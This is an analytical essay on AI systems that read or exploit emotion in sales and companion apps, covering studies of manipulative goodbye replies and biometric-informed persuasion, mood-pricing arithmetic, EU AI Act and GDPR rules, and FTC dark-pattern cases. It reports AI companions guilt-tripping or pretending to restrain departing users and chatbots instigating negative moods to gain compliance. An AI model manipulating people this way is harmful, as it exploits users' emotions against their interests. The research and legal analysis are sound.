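Companion apps offer evidence about timing because many users say goodbye before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real chat records. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye. Some of these apps earn money from advertising and most sell paid extras, so the companies that make them have a reason to keep people talking.

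The researchers then audited six popular apps. For each app, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, produced none. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and the average including Flourish is 31%. Since most conversations in the chat records contained no goodbye, the share of all sessions that end with a manipulative reply must be much lower.

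To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

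| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

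All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment or guilt played a part. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the people used some of their extra messages to say again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

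Some replies were riskier for the firm than others. Pretending to restrain the user, or claiming to exist only for her, made people more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think its maker deserved to be sued. The hint about one more thing kept people longest and did not significantly increase any of these reactions, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. These ratings came from people reading about a fictional company, so they measure what people expected to do, not how many customers a real firm would lose.

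De Freitas and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that an emotional appeal made as someone says goodbye can change behaviour, but they did not test whether reading emotion helps. Everyone in a given group received the same scripted reply, whatever they felt. The app only needed to recognise that the user was leaving, and the researchers themselves found goodbyes in the chat records with a list of 60 common phrases. Longer acquaintance didn't help either, since in another experiment with 1,160 people the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also measured time in the app, which a firm may be able to turn into money, rather than purchases.

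A system can also create the emotion it uses to persuade. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that pessimistic language from a chatbot can put people in a negative emotional state that makes them more likely to comply. The chatbot doesn't need to detect how they felt beforehand. In Cartwright and colleagues' terms, it instigates an emotion and then exploits it. A rule that covered only emotion reading would miss both this and the goodbye messages.

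### Experiments that vary the emotional signal

To test the asymmetry claim directly, researchers have to give the same AI an emotional signal in some conversations and withhold it in others. Wei, Qu and colleagues came close in *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026). In their study, 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the chatbot received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. The headset looked and felt the same throughout, and for the first half of the session participants didn't know the chatbot might be using their measurements.

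While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, having the signals was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale, though the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07. People moved towards its view in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

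This is the best support so far for the claim that a hidden emotional signal makes AI more persuasive, but the chatbot's instructions changed along with its data. In the sensing conversations, the researchers gave it the data and told it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. In the others, it received neither the data nor those instructions. The difference could therefore come from telling the chatbot to think about its listener, even if the data didn't help.

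An earlier test by the same team makes that explanation somewhat less likely. Judges compared replies from a chatbot that had the signals, the instruction to use them, both or neither. They saw emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instruction alone. So the data did affect what the chatbot wrote. But the chatbot may still not have detected how anyone felt, because a model that is given numbers and told to adapt may adapt to noise. The sensors gave only a coarse measure of heart rate. Wei and colleagues call the signals ambiguous and say their result isn't evidence of accurate emotion recognition. In the smartwatch study, pulse data revealed almost nothing about a new wearer's emotions.

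With the signals, the chatbot also asked questions less often (68% of its replies contained a question mark, against 92% without them), and the conversations were shorter. Perhaps people found a chatbot that made statements more convincing than one that kept asking questions. If so, a seller could get the same benefit by telling its chatbot to ask fewer questions, without measuring customers' pulses.

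The researchers could help separate these explanations by adding a condition in which the chatbot gets the same instructions but another person's heart rate and pupil data. If it persuaded just as well, accurate reading of emotions would not be the cause. If it persuaded less well, advocates of a separate rule would have the evidence they need, provided the result held up with far more than 24 people and in a situation where participants could buy something.

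Halfway through the experiment, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage from sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was no longer significant. Their opinions showed no clear change of the same kind. Because disclosure always came at the midpoint, the researchers can't separate its effect from that of tiredness or practice. One participant said that even when she knew about the sensing, she "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

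Commercial data on mood and buying is scarcer still. *NationalMood* (Okoshi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) estimated Yahoo! JAPAN users' moods in three-hour periods from their searches. It then looked back at 100 advertisements, with about 5 billion views and 3 million clicks over 14 days, and compared the estimated moods of people who clicked on each one with those of people who didn't. For six of the 100, the difference in mood went in the same direction on at least 13 of the 14 days, which would almost never happen by chance. People in a good mood were more likely to click on offers containing words such as "free", and people in a bad mood on products that promised relief from something that bothered them.

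Even with that many views, mood was consistently linked to clicks on only a few advertisements. The link may not be due to mood, because the study estimated mood from people's searches. Someone who has been searching for a cure for back pain may score as unhappy and click on an advertisement for back-pain relief, but the advertiser could have chosen it from her searches alone. The study also compared different people, so an advertisement that appeals to people who are usually gloomy would look sensitive to mood even if nobody's clicking changed with their mood. Okoshi and colleagues left it to future work to choose advertisements by mood and measure the result.

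### What a mood estimate is worth to a seller

If distress does change what people will pay, whether the seller can profit depends on how it uses its estimate of their emotional state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the home-goods retailer has 100 customers for a blanket that costs it nothing. Twenty are distressed and would pay 70, and 80 are calm and would pay 40. If the retailer charges everyone 40, all 100 buy and it earns 4,000. If it charges everyone 70, only the distressed customers buy and it earns 1,400.

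If the retailer could identify distressed customers without error, it would charge them 70 and the others 40, and earn 4,600. Its software is less accurate, flagging 70% of the distressed customers (14 people) and 20% of the calm ones (16 people). The retailer charges each flagged customer 70.

| Customers | Revenue at one price of 40 | Revenue when flagged customers pay 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 distressed, flagged | 560 | 980 |
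| 6 distressed, missed | 240 | 240 |
| 16 calm, flagged by mistake | 640 | 0 |
| 64 calm, not flagged | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,780 |

Mood pricing loses the retailer 220. It gains 30 on each distressed customer it identifies but loses 40 on each calm customer it scares away, and there are four times as many calm customers to make mistakes about. If *h* is the share of distressed customers it flags (the hit rate) and *f* the share of calm customers it flags (the false-alarm rate), its gain is

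20*h* × 30 − 80*f* × 40 = 600*h* − 3,200*f*.

This is positive only if the hit rate, *h*, is more than 3,200/600, or about 5.3, times the false-alarm rate, *f*. For the retailer's software, the ratio is 3.5. With the same hit rate, it would have to cut its false alarms from 20% to below about 13% for mood pricing to pay. If only 5 customers in 100 were distressed, the hit rate would have to be more than 25 times the false-alarm rate.

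A chatbot can reduce the cost of its mistakes by bargaining. Suppose it quotes 70 to everyone it flags, then offers a "discount" price of 40 to anyone who hesitates. If half of the wrongly flagged customers accept, the retailer recovers 320 and earns 4,100, slightly more than with a single price. This assumes that the distressed customers pay 70 without hesitating and nobody compares prices with a friend. Even so, software too inaccurate to set a fixed price might be good enough to choose an opening offer.

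Timing an offer is easier. Suppose the retailer instead sells a bedside lamp at a single price of 60, which distressed customers will pay and calm ones won't. If it shows the offer to all 100 customers, it makes 20 sales and wastes 80 offers. If it shows the offer only to the people it flags as distressed, it makes 14 sales and wastes 16. Targeting loses 6 sales but avoids 64 wasted offers, so it is more profitable when a wasted offer costs more than 6/64, or about 9%, of the margin on a sale. With no production costs, the margin is 60 and the threshold is 5.63.

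Even if sending an offer is free, a wasted one can cost the seller money by annoying the customer or taking the place of something she would have bought. If that cost is above 15, a quarter of the margin, showing the lamp to everyone loses money, while showing it only to flagged customers stays profitable until the cost reaches 52.50. The software that failed at mood pricing may therefore be good enough for timing offers. Wrongly flagged customers don't pay more or lose a bargain, so they have little reason to complain, and distressed customers can't detect the targeting by comparing prices. Timing is therefore a more likely commercial use of a mood estimate than pricing, and it is harder to catch.

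But if wasted offers do the retailer no harm, it should show the lamp to everyone and ignore mood. In the companion apps, for example, the hint about one more thing to say kept people talking and provoked little measurable backlash, so an app has no obvious reason to save it for users in a particular mood. A reply that pretends to restrain the user provokes more backlash, and a firm might profit from showing it only to people who would put up with it.

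The retailer would earn the same from any other signal that picked out the same customers, even one unrelated to emotion, such as the time of day. None of the experiments described here measured how many sales a mood estimate adds for a seller that already has such signals.

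## What the EU AI Act and data-protection law restrict

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) restricts some kinds of emotion inference, whether or not they help a company to sell. Most of these rules depend on which signals a system reads and where a company uses it. A supermarket may not use cameras to judge its cashiers' moods, but it may use them to judge its customers' moods if it tells the customers. An online shop doesn't have to tell a customer that its chatbot judges her mood from her typed messages.

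### Which systems count

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". In the Act, biometric data means personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR limits the term to data that can establish who a person is. Software that infers a customer's emotions from her frown on a webcam therefore uses biometric data under the AI Act, even if nobody uses her face to identify her.

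*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) is the fullest official interpretation of these words. It isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission counts gait, voice, eye movements, heartbeat and way of typing as sources of biometric data. It wants authorities to read "emotions" broadly, so that a vendor can't avoid the rules by calling its product a detector of "attitudes".

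The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Legislators had drowsy drivers and pilots in mind, but the exclusion isn't limited to them. If software detected from the midnight shopper's face that she was exhausted and offered her a mattress for that reason, it would not be an emotion recognition system, although tiredness can also weaken judgement. Detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition either, but inferring from the smile that the person is happy does.

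The AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers intentions as well as emotions. A camera system that predicted from a customer's face whether she was about to buy would therefore probably count, even if it never labelled her emotions. The definition would then include some systems that respond to emotion without labelling it, but only those that use biometric data.

### Why an office can't do what a shop can

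Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include warehouses, shops, virtual workspaces and job interviews. Under its interpretation, a call centre can use voice analysis to track anger in callers but not in its staff. A language-learning app can infer the emotions of someone who uses it privately, but not of pupils whose school requires it.

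The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of devices certified under EU product rules, but not general stress monitoring or burnout detection. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property, so an employer can't use it to catch thieves. An employer may measure anxiety in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but can't then use the results to assess that person's work. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't limit the reuse of customers' results in this way, so it wouldn't stop a retailer from passing a customer's distress score from its safety team to its sales team.

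Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two kinds of reason for the ban. One is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. Research on faces, voices and pulses largely supports these concerns. But the technology is no more reliable in shops than in offices, so its unreliability would justify a ban in one as much as in the other.

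The other reason is the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee who objects to the camera may lose her job, while a customer can shop elsewhere. This distinction is sensible when the customer knows about the camera, but less convincing when the system is hidden, because she can't avoid what she doesn't know about. Advocates of a rule on emotional asymmetry could use the Act's reasoning about power, but they would have to show that a seller's power over a customer is comparable to an employer's over its staff.

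A physical shop is also a workplace, and a camera aimed at customers will sometimes record a shop assistant's face. The Commission accepts that systems such as those that detect aggression at a football stadium can't always avoid recording staff. It allows these systems if staff are not the target and the company makes sure they are not harmed as a result.

### What companies owe customers

Emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover are "high-risk" under Annex III of the Act. The resulting duties don't apply yet. Most will fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. It will have to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. It will also have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. A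 vendor that advertises a mood detector as "90% accurate" would therefore have to give buyers some explanation of the figure.

Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires a company that uses an emotion recognition system (the "deployer") to inform everyone exposed to it, including customers. One reason the European Commission gives is that people increasingly encounter emotion recognition without knowing it. The company must inform people by the time they are first exposed, and the duty covers both live readings and recordings it analyses later.

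The notice can be very short. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company must say that the system is operating but need not say why. One example in the guidelines is a pop-up before a computer game telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. A retailer could comply with a similar notice that doesn't mention using the results to choose offers. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring companies to state their purposes for using personal data. The Commission adds that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

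### Four versions of the midnight conversation

Suppose the home-goods retailer could estimate the woman's mood by watching her face through the webcam, listening to her tone of voice, measuring the rhythm of her typing, or reading what she wrote.

| What the software uses | Emotion recognition system? | Must the retailer tell her about it under Article 50(3)? | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|---|---|
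| Facial expression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tone of voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words of her messages | No | No | No |

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act does not ban retailers from inferring customers' emotions, because it covers only workplaces and education. Under the other rules, a retailer must tell a customer if its chat software infers distress from her long pauses and heavy use of the delete key, but not if it infers distress from her writing that her partner has moved out.

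The European Commission's example of excluded text analysis is software that analyses the tone of an article. The exclusion probably also covers private messages, although they are more personal, because the meaning of a sentence is not a characteristic of the writer's body or movements. By the same reasoning, the time of day and the pages a user keeps going back to are not such characteristics either.

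Companies could use the gap deliberately. A system that combines typing rhythm with text is an emotion recognition system, but the retailer could stop measuring the rhythm and still know about the break-up from the text. With a voice assistant, it could convert her speech to text, discard the sound and argue that it analyses only words. It might lose little by doing so, since the best general-purpose model that Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested relied mostly on the words.

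As protection against emotional asymmetry, the definition is almost backwards, because it covers a pulse reading that may reveal nothing but omits a message in which the customer explains what has happened to her. A seller benefits from accurate readings, and language models have generally done better with words than with faces or pulses. Leaving out text makes some sense if legislators were mainly worried about unreliable readings of the body.

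Some of the Act's rules still apply to the retailer's text chatbot. Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that the customer learns she is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. She therefore knows that no human is reading her messages, but not that software is estimating her mood. The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities also apply, because they cover all AI systems, whatever signals they use.

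### Whether the manipulation ban would reach the mattress offer

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. An authority would have to prove every element and a plausible causal link between them.

The technique is probably the easiest element to prove. The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. One of its examples of manipulation, which is close to the midnight case, is an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are more likely to buy.

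Nobody at the retailer has to intend the manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the way its developers reward it. The Commission makes an exception for incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A retailer that developed its own chatbot, rewarded it for revenue and never tested how it treated distressed customers would struggle to rely on that exception.

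The Commission contrasts the secret advertising system with one that openly analyses customers' emotions to support them better, which it regards as persuasion. A retailer that announces its emotion recognition system, as Article 50(3) requires, could therefore argue that it is no longer acting secretly. Recital 29 weakens that defence, because the ban also covers influence that people know about but can't resist. Still, a notice might help the retailer in a dispute even if it gives the customer little protection.

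To prove that the offer distorted her behaviour, an authority would have to show that it appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision and led her to a choice she would not otherwise have made. The Commission sets a demanding standard for an informed decision, which includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Distortion need only be the objective or the effect. If the retailer had instructed its chatbot to press unhappy customers harder, those instructions would be strong evidence of the objective. A chatbot that had learned to do so by itself could also have that objective, because the Commission accepts that a system may pursue implicit objectives that nobody programmed, but an authority might find such an objective hard to prove. If the authority relied on the likely effect instead, it would have little evidence of how much a mood estimate changes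 what people buy.

The requirement of significant harm is the hardest to meet. Financial loss counts, and the relevant factors listed by the Commission include the harm's severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how lasting or reversible it is. EU consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days. In a 2019 case against the German retailer slewo, the Court of Justice applied that right to a mattress even though the buyer had removed its protective film. Buying an unwanted mattress is therefore fairly reversible for a customer who knows her rights and can manage the effort of returning it.

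Small individual losses may not count as significant harm under the Act, even if many customers suffer them. The Commission treats scale as relevant but says that the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case. A retailer that took €5 million by overcharging a million sad customers €5 each might therefore not have caused significant harm. The Commission points out that consumer law has no such threshold.

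Companion apps are more likely to reach the threshold of significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is an app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent, which could lead to harms including suicidal behaviour. But the Commission doesn't expect significant harm from a companion that is merely designed to be more human and engaging, or from a music service that matches songs to moods and avoids too many depressing ones. A few of the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested would almost certainly not reach the threshold, but a pattern of them that fed a compulsion might.

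### A list of vulnerabilities without heartbreak

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their "specific social or economic situation". Unlike under the manipulation ban, an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, but it must still show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

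The list doesn't include emotional states. The European Commission accepts that a vulnerability can be emotional, but only if it results from one of the three listed causes. It excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone can experience them, and heartbreak is presumably excluded too. The Commission does count some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or excessive debt, as a social or economic situation, so the woman might still qualify if the separation had left her unable to pay her bills.

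Two people with the same distress score could therefore have different protection. A heartbroken 16-year-old may qualify because of her age, and someone with long-term depression because of a disability. A 35-year-old equally distressed after a break-up has to rely on the manipulation ban, which the Commission says may cover people whose weaknesses aren't on the list. Software that produces a distress score usually can't distinguish between these people, so a careful company would have to treat them all as protected or collect more information about them, and collecting more would recreate CIPL's vulnerability paradox.

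The narrow list of bans in Article 5 is consistent with the size of the penalties. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such fines would be hard to justify for every offer timed to reach a customer who is unhappy. The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable shortly before most of the Act took effect.

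| AI Act rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerabilities, and on emotion inference at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties to tell people about AI chatbots and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities and procedures that companies would need. Until those duties apply, a retailer can install an emotion-reading camera that its maker has not put through the Act's checks, as long as the retailer informs customers and complies with other law.

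Some products may never face those checks. The high-risk duties won't apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. One unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. That gives vendors a reason to launch early, although frequently updated software may lose the exemption sooner than a camera would.

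The exemption probably doesn't cover the duty to inform customers. The omnibus's recitals describe it as a grace period from the rules for high-risk systems, and the European Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the transparency duties. A company could still claim that the exemption covers this duty, because its wording refers to the whole AI Act and not only to the high-risk duties.

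The omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. EU legislators showed that they can extend the list of prohibited practices within two years of the Act's entry into force, but they did not add anything about emotion in commerce or extend the definition of emotion recognition to cover text.

Who enforces these rules depends on how the company built its system. The omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge when the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the system based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and when the AI is built into a very large online platform. A home-goods retailer that runs its chatbot on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes supervision of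 the Act's bans as highly fragmented. A shopper who suspected that a chatbot had exploited her mood would have trouble working out where to complain.

### When a mood becomes health data

The omnibus leaves the GDPR's protection in place, and the GDPR makes no general distinction between text and biometric signals. It applies to the estimate of the woman's mood, even a wrong one, if the retailer can link it to her. In Nowak, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments of a person are also personal data.

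The GDPR applies stricter rules to a list of special categories of data, which does not include emotion. Biometric data is on the list only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely, so data from a webcam that reads expressions without identifying anyone doesn't qualify on that ground. Health data is also on the list, and it includes information that reveals a person's mental health. A score for "signs of depression" would almost certainly count as health data, while a label such as "sad this evening" probably would not. A remark that someone can't sleep falls somewhere between the two.

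The most important ruling on such borderline data is the Court of Justice's 2022 decision in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required certain people connected with public bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online, including the names of spouses and partners. The names did not directly reveal sexual orientation, which is special-category data, but readers could often deduce it by comparing the declarant's name with the partner's. The Court held that publishing the names was therefore processing of special-category data.

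If the woman in the midnight conversation gives her former partner's name, or writes "my girlfriend" or "my husband", her message may reveal her sexual orientation. Under the ruling, the message could then qualify for stricter protection, even if her sadness about the breakup would not qualify it.

Two other rulings make the protection harder to avoid. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the customer might be buying them for someone else. A retailer therefore couldn't defend a depression score by showing that its software was unreliable or that it only wanted to make a sale. At least for health data, this removes the defence that sceptics of emotion inference feared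 a new rule would create.

None of these cases concerned an inferred mood, and a court might hesitate to extend them to one. If every sign of unhappiness were health data, even an ordinary complaint about a late delivery could qualify. The classification would matter more if the EU adopted the Digital Fairness Act's proposed ban on advertising that uses special-category data.

### Consent, purpose and accuracy

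If the mood estimate is health data, the retailer will in practice need explicit consent before using it to sell. The GDPR's exception for information that people have manifestly made public doesn't cover a private chat with a shop. If the estimate is ordinary personal data, the retailer may try to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, which it must weigh against the customer's interests and reasonable expectations. In the Meta case, the Court held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect personalised advertising based on their data without their consent. A shop recommending its own goods would argue that customers expect recommendations, but they may not expect ones based on their distress.

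Valid consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The woman might have given it months earlier, when she opened an account and had no reason to foresee this situation, or the chatbot might ask for it that night, while she is still upset. She can withdraw consent at any time and object to direct marketing without giving a reason, but she is unlikely to do either if she can't tell from the mattress offer that her mood prompted it.

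The GDPR also partly addresses the advocates' complaint that the woman didn't mention her break-up to help the retailer sell to her. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specified purposes and can't use it in ways incompatible with them. This is the closest current data law comes to a rule that covers her typed message whether or not it reveals anything about her health. But the company writes the statement of purposes, and "to answer your questions and recommend products" might cover the mattress recommendation unless an authority found it too vague.

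People also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Most advertisements don't have that much effect, but Europe's data-protection authorities accepted in 2018 guidance that some may, for instance when a company uses what it knows about a person's vulnerabilities. In principle, the right could therefore cover some advertising based on a person's emotions, though the case is stronger for a loan offered to someone in financial trouble than for a mattress offered to someone who is sad.

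Finally, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A mood can change within hours, so a retailer that still treats the woman as distressed the next afternoon may be using outdated information. It could avoid the problem by recording "70% likely to be distressed at 23:50", which remains an accurate record of what the software estimated. She has a right to have errors corrected, but to use it she would have to find out about the estimate and tell the retailer how she really felt. The retailer could also comply by buying more accurate software, which would increase the asymmetry.

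## What dark-pattern enforcement already reaches

The FTC reached two of the largest consumer settlements in its history by using general consumer law, and in one case a statute on subscriptions, against dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Neither case depended on a law about emotions or biometric data. If the same law covers a mattress offer timed to a customer's distress, a separate rule for emotion-reading AI is harder to justify.

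The FTC can challenge a practice as deceptive or as unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Unfairness requires substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The agency doesn't have to show in either case that the company meant any harm. But to win a civil penalty for breaking a rule, it must show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was illegal, which makes internal emails valuable evidence.

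### The purchase button in Fortnite

Epic Games lets people play Fortnite for free and sells outfits and dance moves for a virtual currency called V-Bucks. The FTC's *In the Matter of Epic Games, Inc.*, a complaint and settlement order from 2023, describes a shop in which players could easily buy things by accident. On a phone, the preview button for an outfit was directly below the purchase button. On a PlayStation controller, the square button changed the style of an outfit the player already owned, but in the shop it bought the item. A single press charged the player, with no confirmation screen. Epic also saved payment cards by default, and for more than a year children could buy V-Bucks on a parent's card without a password.

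Anyone with a phone or a controller could check this design. The FTC also had more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, and emails in which Epic's staff repeatedly recommended a confirmation step. Epic feared that a confirmation button would lead to "a decent number of people second guessing their purchase". A designer who had hidden the refund link reported that no player found it in the latest round of testing, and a superior told him it was "perfect where it is at".

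Epic had measured the effect of one design change. It had introduced an "Undo" button, which many players used to reverse accidental purchases. It then renamed the button, made it smaller, moved it to the bottom of the screen and required players to hold it down. The share of eligible purchases that players permanently reversed fell by about 35%. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but few regulators get such direct evidence of how a design affected customers' choices.

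The FTC charged Epic with two unfair practices: billing people without their express, informed consent, and locking the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Epic agreed to pay $245 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC later announced refunds of more than $72 million to players. Under the order, Epic must obtain express, informed consent to charges, and the design of its screens must not have the effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". That phrase could also describe a manipulative chatbot, but the restriction applies only to Epic, when it seeks consent to a charge.

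### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

The Amazon case concerned Prime, a $139-a-year subscription that includes faster delivery. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), Amazon interrupted shoppers on their way to checkout with a page about Prime. A prominent orange button offered free two-day shipping and enrolled anyone who clicked it. To decline, shoppers had to find a much less conspicuous link, which in one version read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

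Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Courthouse News reported that, by the FTC's count, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and 15 options, while joining took one or two clicks.

Amazon's documents mentioned "accidental" sign-ups. In a 2019 survey, some former subscribers said they had cancelled because they never meant to join, though the number is redacted in the public complaint. In one internal memo, Amazon staff rejected a clearer sign-up process because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. The FTC later quoted an internal comment that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world".

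The FTC relied on its general powers and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 statute. When an online seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, ROSCA requires the seller to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*).

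On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the first of these duties by taking billing information at checkout before disclosing all the terms. He also rejected Amazon's argument that the statute was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The parties settled during the trial, so the jury never decided whether Amazon's pages had manipulated anyone.

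Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation had affected 35 million people. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*, its spokesman said the company had "always followed the law".

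The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and automatic renewal on the sign-up page, and let people cancel by the same means they used to join. It also uses customers' later behaviour as evidence of whether they meant to join. Customers who enrolled through one of the disputed pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period received automatic refunds of up to $51. A regulator might similarly use mattress returns as evidence of what buyers intended, although people also return things for reasons unrelated to how the seller persuaded them.

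### Measuring what a design does

The FTC had company documents, but researchers can also measure a dark pattern's effect without them. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz did so in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They gave nearly 2,000 American adults a survey about privacy, then offered them a data-protection plan that was free at first and later had a monthly fee. Participants believed the offer was real. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the sign-up screens.

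| Version | How people could refuse | Share who signed up |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Choose "decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | Pass over a recommended "accept" option, then choose a statement that they did not want to protect their data | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | Do the same, then sit through timed pages about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question | 41.9% |

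People were randomly assigned to the versions, so the differences between the groups measure the effect of the screens. A court could also compare a disputed design with the neutral version. Raising the plan's price barely changed how many people accepted it, which suggests that many of them were not weighing its value.

The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one produced no comparable backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore prefer mild dark patterns. Similarly, the safest way for a companion app to manipulate a user who was saying goodbye was to hint that it had one more thing to say. People with less education were also more susceptible to the mild version.

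In a second, larger experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Messages urging people to act now did not increase sign-ups, so the midnight discount might help the home-goods retailer less than it hopes. But the researchers tested the general public, and distressed people may respond differently. They also tested fixed screens, which they could show unchanged to hundreds of people.

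### The click-to-cancel rule

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general rule, known as "click to cancel", so that it would not have to rely on individual cases. The rule would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. It would have covered all subscriptions, however they were sold, while ROSCA covers only online sales.

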